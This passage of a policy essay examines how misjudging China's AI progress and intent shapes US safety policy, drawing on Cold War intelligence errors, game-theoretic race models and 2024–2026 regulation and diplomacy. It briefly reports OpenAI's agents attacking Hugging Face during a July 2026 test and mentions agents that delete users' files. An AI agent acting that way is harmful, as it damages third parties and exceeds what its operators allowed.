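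The Soviet bomb, by contrast, came sooner than American officials expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, partly because he believed that America and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore. Soviet engineers managed with poorer ore. Spies probably saved them a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, but without that help the test would still have come in 1950 or 1951, well before the CIA's date. Groves's mistake is a reason to doubt that a shortage of chips will hold China back for good, though finding ore is much easier than building an advanced chip factory.

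These cases are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they can't show how often governments judge rivals correctly. A country can also err in both directions about the same rival, as America did when it underestimated the Soviet Union in 1949 and overestimated it six years later. After the surprises of Pearl Harbor and the Soviet atomic test, American analysts had good reason to prefer an estimate that was too high to one that was too low.

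### Worst cases and mirror images

Analysts who advise an army usually face worse consequences for underestimating an enemy than for overestimating one. Suppose that missing a real missile is three times as bad as counting one that doesn't exist. The figure that minimizes the expected harm is then the 75th percentile, the number that has a 75% chance of being high enough. A general can sensibly plan for that number, but it isn't the best guess, and repeating it as one does harm. Safety margins can also compound. If three offices in turn each add 25% to be safe, the final figure is almost double the original.

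This worst-case reasoning is sound only if overestimating a rival does little harm. That may be roughly true of tanks, where a mistake means building more than needed, but it isn't true if fear of the rival makes an AI developer skip its safety tests.

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and plans as one's own side does, can make an estimate too high or too low. The US Air Force relied on long-range bombers and expected the Soviet Union to build a similar fleet. By the usual account, the Soviets also deceived it at a 1955 air show, where ten bombers flew past the crowd, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers counted 28. Soviet leaders in fact spent much of their money on missiles and weapons that could reach only Europe.

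The same habit led the US Navy to underestimate Japan at Pearl Harbor. American torpedoes dived deep when aircraft dropped them, so the Navy assumed that a shallow harbour was safe from them. Japanese engineers had fitted theirs with wooden fins to keep them near the surface. The Navy warned in June 1941 that torpedoes might work in shallower water, but commanders in Hawaii did not put out torpedo nets.

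American policymakers have projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China, according to Transformer. Graham Webster of Stanford University told the publication that Americans treat achieving AGI as a heroic story in which one laboratory opens a new era for humanity. He sees no such "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. This fits the evidence that Beijing plans mainly for AI in industry. But people who dismiss the danger can also project their views onto China. An American official who thinks AGI is hype may assume, with no evidence beyond his own opinion, that Chinese officials privately agree with him.

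### Copyists and the faceless menace

Before 1941 many Americans and Britons thought the Japanese could build only inferior copies of Western aircraft, and some experts maintained that Japanese pilots had poor eyesight. John Dower's history *War Without Mercy* (1986) describes how quickly this picture reversed after Pearl Harbor, when people began to see the Japanese as supermen, a stereotype that was no more accurate. Early in 1942 General John DeWitt argued for removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and he took the absence of any sabotage so far as a sign that it was coming. Since actual sabotage would also have supported his argument, nothing Japanese Americans did could have counted against it.

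Both stereotypes appear in talk about Chinese AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent expressed the copyist one when he said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. There is real evidence that Chinese companies distil, but it would be prejudice to conclude from this that they can't invent anything, and Huawei's 2019 chip design already contradicts that conclusion. People drew a similar conclusion from Japan's licensed copies of foreign aircraft before they encountered the Zero, an original Japanese fighter that outclassed most Allied aircraft in Asia.

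One mistake is to treat "China" as a single actor, and to read a start-up's ambition, a general's article and a city's subsidy as parts of the same plan. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the research organisation New America, argues for seeing China as "a complex and pluralistic society with robust internal debate" instead. An easy check is to ask whether the same evidence would seem alarming if it came from a European country. For example, France's Mistral got a lower safety grade than DeepSeek, but hardly anyone took the grade as evidence about the French in general.

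### Who promoted the race story

During the missile gap, the US Air Force gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did, and it stood to get most of the new American missiles. Rendall and colleagues liken such cases to the technology industry's lobbying today. In both, groups with privileged information and a stake in competition describe the foreign threat to everyone else.

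*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who promoted the story of a US-China AI race between 2017 and 2025. Liu presented much of the study in her article for Transformer. Soon after China published its 2017 AI plan, Booz Allen and CSIS, a Washington research organisation, said in a sponsored magazine article that America was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

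In another of the study's cases from 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The New Yorker, which reported the conversation, quoted an official who later decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey of AGI projects found no such programme. The survey could have missed a secret one, but nobody has since produced evidence of the one Altman described.

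Other companies used the story for their own purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the US Senate after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Total American investment was far larger than Chinese investment, so his claim could at most be true of some narrower category of spending. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir, whose head also warned of Chinese AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for a national AI plan, which mentioned China in every proposal and more than 30 times in total. Some companies have also used the story to oppose particular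 safety laws.

Their policies often conflicted. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales so that China would lose the race, while Nvidia wanted to sell more chips, arguing that America wins by sharing its technology. Their agreement about the race is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because both sides needed the same premise to get a hearing. Sacks described Washington to Liu this way: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from others.

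Someone who stands to gain from a claim can still be right. Claire Chennault, an American who advised the Chinese air force, came to Washington in 1940 to ask for fighter aircraft, so he had a strong motive to exaggerate Japanese air power. His reports on the Zero, a Japanese fighter, were still broadly correct, but by his own account the War Department ignored them. The study shows who gained from the race story, but its claim that the story is false depends on separate evidence about what China is doing.

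A motive does change how much the claim itself counts as evidence. Suppose a company would warn of a Chinese AGI project 90% of the time if there were one and 80% of the time if there weren't. A listener who thought such a project 50% likely should move only to 53% on hearing the warning. If the company produced documents or satellite pictures, the listener could judge those on their merits.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded both critics of the race story and some of the institutions they criticise, which makes it hard to guess anyone's conclusions from who funds them. The foundation, which is concerned with global catastrophic risks, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu was a resident journalist, and it funded CSET and RAND, which Liu lists among the groups that shaped President Biden's China policy.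 It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and it has close links with Anthropic. Liu discloses these ties in her article. Emery-Xu and colleagues' work on races also received money from the foundation.

### A model of a dangerous race

A false estimate of a rival wastes money in any arms race. If the technology is itself dangerous, the error can also change how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this effect.

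Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

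A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses its safety in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues only sketch the reasoning for the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability, but with two teams it takes a few lines. Suppose the leader is ahead by *L* and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must accept a safety level just below *s* − *L*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *L* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It will leave the leader alone as long as

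s − L ≤ (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L* ÷ *e*. If the leader were any safer than that, the follower would overtake. If it were any less safe, it would still win, but with a needlessly high risk of disaster. It therefore chooses

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if that is smaller

A developer with a big lead over a rival that doesn't mind losing doesn't need to take any safety risks. As the lead shrinks or the enmity grows, it takes more risks.

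### What a wrong belief does to the leader

Suppose enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.3. A leader that knows its lead chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If it wrongly believes the lead is only 0.1, perhaps because of an inflated intelligence report, it chooses 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, because with a safety level of 0.3 it couldn't have lost even to a follower that took no precautions.

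| Enmity | Lead the leader believes it has | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The same error raises the risk more when enmity is lower. Underestimating the lead by 0.2 adds 20 percentage points to the risk at an enmity of 1, and 40 points at an enmity of 0.5. The increase is smaller at the higher enmity because the leader was already taking so many risks that it had less safety left to give up.

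A wrong belief about the rival's intent works in much the same way. In this derivation, the *follower's* enmity limits the leader's safety level, because the leader is guarding against the follower's temptation to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, a leader that correctly puts the follower's enmity at 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it wrongly believes the follower sees losing as no better than a catastrophe, it chooses 0.3. American developers could therefore estimate China's capabilities accurately and still take too many risks because they had misread its motives.

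Dismissing a rival is also dangerous. Suppose that at an enmity of 1 the true lead is only 0.1. With correct beliefs, the risk of disaster would be 90%. But suppose the leader believes its lead is 0.3 and relaxes. A follower that notices the mistake can win with a safety level just under 0.2, which makes the risk about 80%. A follower that doesn't notice expects a much faster leader, so it takes no precautions, wins, and is certain to cause a disaster. Whether complacency raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on what the follower knows, but the complacent leader loses the race in both cases.

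### When knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that better intelligence often doesn't help, though the example might suggest otherwise. They compared races in which teams know no one's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The risks below are calculated from their formulas for two teams. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown, and a wider range means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

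| Enmity | Range of capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or spoil one they would have won anyway. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks with safety. If they also know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races, in which a small sacrifice of safety can change the winner.

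The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other is too strong. In the bottom row of the table, sharing everything is safer than each team knowing only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this later in the paper, and suggest more sharing when enmity is low and capability matters little.

Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify the finding further. In the original model the higher score always wins, but research involves luck, so they let the weaker side win sometimes:

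chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1 in the score, the chance of winning is 52% if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. When decisiveness is low, giving up safety barely raises the chance of winning, so both sides are careful. In the simulations with enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information until decisiveness reached about 6, and less safe above that.

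They illustrate the model with four cases. The space race was close and public, and the United States hurried after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. In the missile race the gap was large but hidden, and the Americans hurried because they wrongly thought they were behind. Countries that know they are far behind have mostly accepted the treaty against spreading nuclear weapons, and South Africa avoided a race by building its bombs in secret. These cases are hand-picked, though, and the missile build-up is an odd example of cutting corners on safety. The risk in the model comes from the technology failing, whereas the main risk of 1,000 missiles was that someone would fire them.

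Developers can also be wrong about how decisive a race is. If they think a small lead will settle everything, they act accordingly, even when it won't. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against hype about rapid, certain progress. The claim that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the world could therefore make developers less careful, even if everyone knew how far behind China is.

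Armstrong and colleagues' preference for ignorance also depends on the teams having no way to make a deal. Ignorance may calm such teams, but it can keep rivals who could cooperate from reaching an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that, when the danger is high relative to profits, would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing until someone else gives up. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities similarly make it harder to sustain pacing.

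### Where real races differ

Nobody knows how to convert a six-month lag into a lead of 0.3, or how to measure enmity, so the 70% and 90% above are illustrations, not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more useful than its size, but even the direction depends on assumptions that often fail.

In the model, precautions only slow a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a product better, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or attacks other companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which safety and research progress support each other. To the extent this is true, a frightened leader has less to gain from skipping precautions.

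The model also fixes each team's capability. If the leader takes more care, the follower comes closer to winning but doesn't become any less capable. In practice an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, as ChinaTalk argued, and a leader that ignored this would overestimate how much of its lead it would lose by being careful.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a race has a single finishing line and one chance of disaster, which the winner causes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, long before anyone had won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser add to the danger too, both sides became less careful, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit. If nobody knows anyone's capability, enmity is 1 and both sides contribute equally to the danger, safety can fall by half under their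 formula.

In the model, every team also has the same enmity towards every other. If the derivation is extended to several rivals with different enmities, the leader's safety depends on the rival with the smallest ratio of lead to enmity. Anthropic could therefore have more reason to worry about Moonshot AI than about OpenAI, even though the second-best developer in the world is usually another American company. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of an American competitor with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one with an enmity of 1. The American competitor would allow a safety level of 0.5 and the Chinese one only 0.3, although it is much further behind. If the leader has exaggerated the Chinese competitor's enmity and the true figure is 0.5, the limit from China rises to 0.6, and the American competitor's limit of 0.5 applies instead.

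A government or company may not calculate an equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. Participants responded to their opponent's last move and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain these choices. A laboratory game differs greatly from a national AI programme, but the result supports the idea that a competitor who wrongly believes they are behind will take more risks.

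However, a state that is behind doesn't always use a risky technology. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, one that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does so only if it catches up with the leader. China's hostility and capability therefore matter more than the fact that it is behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. If American developers believe that Chinese ones are reckless, they may become more reckless themselves, even if the belief is wrong. There is reason to doubt that the assumption about democracies holds for AI, because market position seemed to matter more than government in the safety grades of Western and Chinese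 companies.

### How a false story can come true

A wrong belief about a rival can also change how the rival behaves, because the rival sees the response and, in a security dilemma, can't easily tell defensive steps from aggressive ones. Rendall and colleagues argue that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race story takes hold. In their account, Americans wrongly believe that China is racing to AGI, so they speed up and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders see a rival trying to dominate them and start a race of their own, which the Americans take as proof that they were right.

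The American steps have happened, at least in part. The Chinese response is harder to find, since Beijing's plans still prioritize using AI in industry. Some evidence suggests that the story weakens the position of people in China who want more caution. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told her group that this made things very hard for those arguing for safeguards. This is only one remark, and Chinese officials have since talked more about loss of control.

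If China started racing, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the warnings had been right or had caused the race. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China would race whatever America did, and that an American crash programme would raise this to 60%. If America launched the programme and China then raced, there would be a two-thirds chance that the programme had provoked the race, yet the race would look like proof that the programme was necessary.

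America's false belief in a missile gap may have helped create a real one. America built over 1,000 missiles in response to the supposed Soviet lead, and the Soviet Union did overtake it in intercontinental missiles around 1970, about a decade after the false alarm. The American build-up wasn't the only cause, since Soviet leaders had also had to back down over Cuba in 1962.

The race for the atomic bomb drew in the Soviet Union, which the Americans weren't worrying about. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how American physicists began to conceal their results on fission around 1940. In the model, secrecy is safer in the last stage of a decisive race. But in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that leading American physicists no longer appeared in the journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union had to build a bomb without delay. The Americans had concealed their results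 to keep them from Germany, which by 1942 had almost given up on building a bomb.

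## What these judgements have done to safety policy

American officials and companies have used beliefs about China to justify tighter chip controls, looser safety rules and, since September 2026, talks with Beijing. The usual argument for looser safety rules is that if America slows down, China will pull ahead.

### What the argument has to prove

People usually make this argument about AI as a whole, but lawmakers vote on particular rules. To count against a particular rule, such as compulsory testing before release, it needs five premises:

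1. The rule would slow American developers noticeably. This needs evidence about the rule itself, such as how many weeks the tests take and what other work has to stop.
2. Chinese developers wouldn't slow down by as much. This needs evidence about how much of their progress comes from following American work.
3. The difference would use up the American lead before the rule had done its job. This needs a measured lag and an estimate of how much time the safety work requires.
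4. China could then do serious harm that America couldn't prevent. This needs evidence about Chinese intentions, and about whether a lead in AI gives its holder power over other countries.
5. That harm, allowing for how likely it is, would be worse than the harm the rule prevents. This needs estimates of both risks.

The public debate is mostly about the lag, which is relevant only to the third premise. The first premise is easier to check, and it is weak for many rules. A test that delays every release by a month shortens the lead by one month in total, because the company can work on its next model while testers examine the finished one.

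### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that a lead in AI gives a country time for safety work. A country two years ahead could use some of that time to make its AI reliable once it became dangerous, while a country two months ahead would have no margin. He therefore wanted America to build quickly and guard its laboratories' secrets, so that it would have time for this work later.

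One reason to save the time for later is that safety researchers may need advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the common arguments for racing. Amodei uses the same reasoning to explain why he changed his mind and now supports slowing down. He writes that studying the dangers of AI models in 2023 was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal.

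He also accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. He warns, in a passage Qian quotes, that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow by more than their lead. His plan therefore combines slower development at home with efforts to keep the lead as large as possible.

A company still has to decide to use its lead over China to slow down, and its lead over other American companies may be smaller. If OpenAI stopped for six months, Anthropic would overtake it long before DeepSeek did. Amodei proposes that companies in democracies coordinate, though he admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

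American companies have used very little of their seven-month lead for safety so far. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 took up at most 7% of it. Because that pause followed an accident, it's weak evidence that a company with a comfortable lead will choose to be careful.

### How long a lead lasts

If a leader's normal pace is 1, and the follower normally moves at the same pace, then

months until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace)

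If America is eight months ahead and slows to half its normal pace while China doesn't slow, America's lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. A four-month lead would be gone after eight months.

If the follower depends on the leader's work and falls to three-quarters of its normal pace, the eight-month lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month and lasts 32 months. The last column of the table shows how much later the leader reaches a given level of AI than it would have at full speed, which is the time it gains for safety work.

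| Lead | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Lead lasts | Time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | half | full | 16 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | half | full | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | three-quarters | full | 32 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | half | three-quarters | 32 months | 16 months |

If the follower keeps its full speed, the time gained always equals the lead, however gently the leader slows. Amodei describes this limit, but it is a problem for his own plan. He writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of six or seven months can't provide an extra year if China doesn't slow down. Even the longest lag in Epoch AI's record, 14 months in May 2024, would only just have been enough for one year.

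If the follower's progress depended on the leader's, the same seven-month lead would last 28 months and provide 14 months for safety, enough to cover the year. The second premise, that China wouldn't slow down as much, therefore matters as much as the size of the lead.

The best estimate of that dependence comes from ChinaTalk, which draws on work by the Institute for Progress, an American research organisation. The top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Past improvements in AI from added computing power suggest that this should put them about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is about half that, and the Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation. China would therefore be about 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

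These figures measure the size of the gap, not how fast China would move behind a slower leader, so three-quarters is only an assumption. Chinese developers would still have the American models and methods already public, and could keep learning from them for a while. But a country that owes half its position to following the leader is unlikely to keep its full speed for years when there is less to follow.

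Cutting off distillation would lengthen America's lead, perhaps to 13 months, but a China that no longer learned from American models wouldn't slow down when America did. If America slowed to half pace, a 13-month lead over an independent China would give it 13 extra months for safety work. A lead of six and a half months would give it the same amount if China still depended on American models and slowed to three-quarters pace as a result. On these assumptions, Washington could work for years to widen its lead and end up with no more time for safety than it has now.

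The effect on America's lead also depends on how it slows down. If 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three months, so laboratories that gave up half their chips would lose roughly three months of lead. Alternatively, they could keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true gap, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to copy. However, the gap between publicly released models would shrink, so Chinese developers would appear to be catching up even while the policy was working.

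Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also concludes that America's lead is large enough for it to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He argues that as AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly runs the researchers as well as their experiments. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies couldn't. If five American companies split their country's chips equally, each would have only 1.8 times the Chinese total.

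### The case against racing, and the replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In their example, which uses points only to rank the outcomes, a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races.

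They object that people who favour racing leave out much of the danger, including war and loss of control. Suppose any race costs both sides 1.5 points in added risk:

| Outcome for one side | Without the added risk | With the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | −1.5 |

Each side now does best by holding back if the other does too. Racing is still the best response to a rival that is certain to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that it might then be justified. But they find it implausible that China is certain to race, and they point out that America can influence what China does.

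A defender of racing can reply that the added risk is smaller. If it lowers the payoff by less than one point, racing alone is again the best choice. A defender could also draw on Aschenbrenner's argument and reply that a side racing alone has time to be careful, so it adds less risk than two sides racing each other. If the added risk lowered a lone racer's payoff by only half a point, to 3.5, the prisoner's dilemma would return. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a leader with nobody close behind would take more care.

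Rendall and colleagues recommend that America improve safety both alone and with other countries. Acting alone makes sense because an American AI out of control would harm Americans whatever China did. Even if a careless Chinese developer might cause the same disaster a few months later, the delay would give people time to learn how to prevent it, and America could share what it learned.

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, disputes the second premise. He writes that the claim "if we slow down, China won't" isn't based on facts, because China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world. That is weak evidence, since most of the binding Chinese rules govern models' output and don't limit their capabilities. His other example, that Beijing makes its companies get approval to buy Nvidia chips, is better evidence because the requirement does slow them down.

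Graylin puts the American lead at only two to three months, well below most measurements. If he were right, and America slowed to half its pace while China kept its speed, America would lose its lead in four to six months, which would support his opponents' argument. He thinks the lead doesn't matter much, because competitors quickly copy any advance in software. He notes that even America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

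Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In 2024, Aschenbrenner proposed that America offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. With no hope of winning, China might well accept, but it might also do something desperate first, which is the danger of war that Rendall and colleagues describe.

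### How large a lead would be enough

Qian found that people in Washington wanted stricter chip controls first, so that they could feel comfortable slowing down later. Nobody could tell her how large a lead they needed, so she concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

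It is reasonable to want a larger lead as a precaution, since no exact number is possible and China may have models that nobody outside has seen, or may make a sudden advance. But this has to be weighed against the risks that developers take while they hurry.

A rough answer to Qian's question is possible once someone decides how much time safety work needs:

lead needed = time needed × (follower's pace − leader's pace) ÷ (1 − leader's pace)

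If America halved its pace of development to gain an extra year, it would need a 12-month lead if China didn't slow down, or a six-month lead if China slowed to three-quarters of its pace. The present lead is about enough for the second case. People could dispute every number in this calculation, but they could also investigate them. Nobody can test the claim that the lead is too small unless its supporters say how large a lead would be enough.

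With no agreed figure for how far China is behind, people draw opposite conclusions from roughly the same gap. In June 2026, according to Axios, David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that America had only a six-to-nine-month lead. Three months later, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that slowing down needn't endanger the Western lead because China was too far behind.

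### What governments decided, and whether China was the reason

Politicians often have several reasons for a decision and may not give the real one. A useful test is whether they would probably have decided differently if Chinese AI had been years further behind.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, which didn't mention China, he objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost instead of how people used them.

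China was prominent in the campaign, but there is no good evidence that fear of China decided the outcome. It may have influenced Newsom in private, but opponents had plenty of other arguments, including the burden on start-ups and developers of open-weight models. A year later he signed SB 53, the milder law on safety plans and incident reports, which he probably would not have done if he thought that any safety law would give China the lead.

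In July 2024, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Sacks used China to justify a decision that predated R1, saying the model proved Trump right because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

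The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state rules on AI and building data centres faster. It also includes some safety measures, such as testing models for national security risks and research into how AI systems work internally.

China's influence is clearer in how the administration presented this plan than in what the plan contained. Several officials doubted that AGI was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction", according to Transformer. For Sacks, winning meant the world using American technology. An administration with these views would probably have wanted most of the same plan even if there had been no Chinese competitor. President Biden's officials had also believed America was in a race with China, and had concluded that it should restrict chip sales.

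Arguments about China don't always succeed in Washington. Opponents of state AI laws warned that a patchwork of them would let China surge ahead, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill.

In May 2026 the White House reportedly postponed an executive order on AI. The delay is poor evidence of a motive, since it had other possible causes. The following month, Axios blamed slow preparations for AI-powered hacking on infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risks. The Commerce Department also suspended Claude Fable 5 that month, despite concern about China.

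A month later, after Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models, many people in Washington thought the American lead had shrunk to weeks. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that officials were asking how tightly to control access to American models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight ones. Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post. On Epoch AI's scores, Moonshot AI's model was still more than four months behind, so part of the urgency probably came from underestimating the lag.

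In September 2026, China was most clearly the stated reason for not slowing down. Alberto reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Trump rejected it. Kumari reports that Trump argued America couldn't risk losing its lead. The government imposed no slowdown, but later that month it obtained a voluntary agreement from leading companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord recommended steps similar to the embedded outside evaluators Amodei had proposed.

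Trump might have refused a slowdown even without China as a rival. In November he called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The argument about China may have had more effect on people who do want stronger rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. His is the best-known proposal for slowing down, yet he also accepts that China limits how far America can go.

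### Which laws reach developers abroad

Some safety laws also apply to foreign companies. This weakens the claim that regulation burdens only a country's own developers, but each law leaves large gaps.

| Rule | When it reaches a foreign developer | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It offers a model in the EU, or people there use its system's output | Military use, and models that it keeps at home |
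| California's SB 53 | It trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Models below that size |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | It offers a frontier model in New York | Models below the law's size limit |
| Bans on DeepSeek in government | Officials want to use it on government devices | Everyone outside government |

The EU AI Act reaches furthest because it applies to companies that offer models in the EU, even if they are based in China. Posting a model online for Europeans to download counts as offering it. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

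These laws use the amount of computing power in training as a sign of danger. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's limit. For a language model, a common estimate is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters in use at one time × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3, the model behind R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is a third of the limit above which the EU's main safety duties apply and 3% of California's limit. R1, the Chinese model that most alarmed Washington, would therefore not have been subject to the main safety duties in either place, although the European Commission can add a model below the limit to its list of models that are.

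Newer Chinese models are larger, and some may exceed the European limit on computing power used in training. But a follower that learns from a leader's methods and outputs can build an equally capable model with less computing power, so such a limit will tend to miss followers. California's strictest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would include Alibaba but probably not a small company such as DeepSeek.

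Australia, Taiwan and Texas were among the governments that banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025. The bans keep government data off DeepSeek's servers, but they don't make the model safer or affect criminals who download it.

None of these laws applies to a Chinese laboratory that trains a dangerous model and uses it only inside China. They can set conditions for selling AI in a market but can't slow research elsewhere. Only the Chinese government can slow research in China, which is one reason to negotiate with it.

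### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular talks followed. In September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a channel for AI concerns, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported. At the end of the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

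ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except in what they call the technology. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

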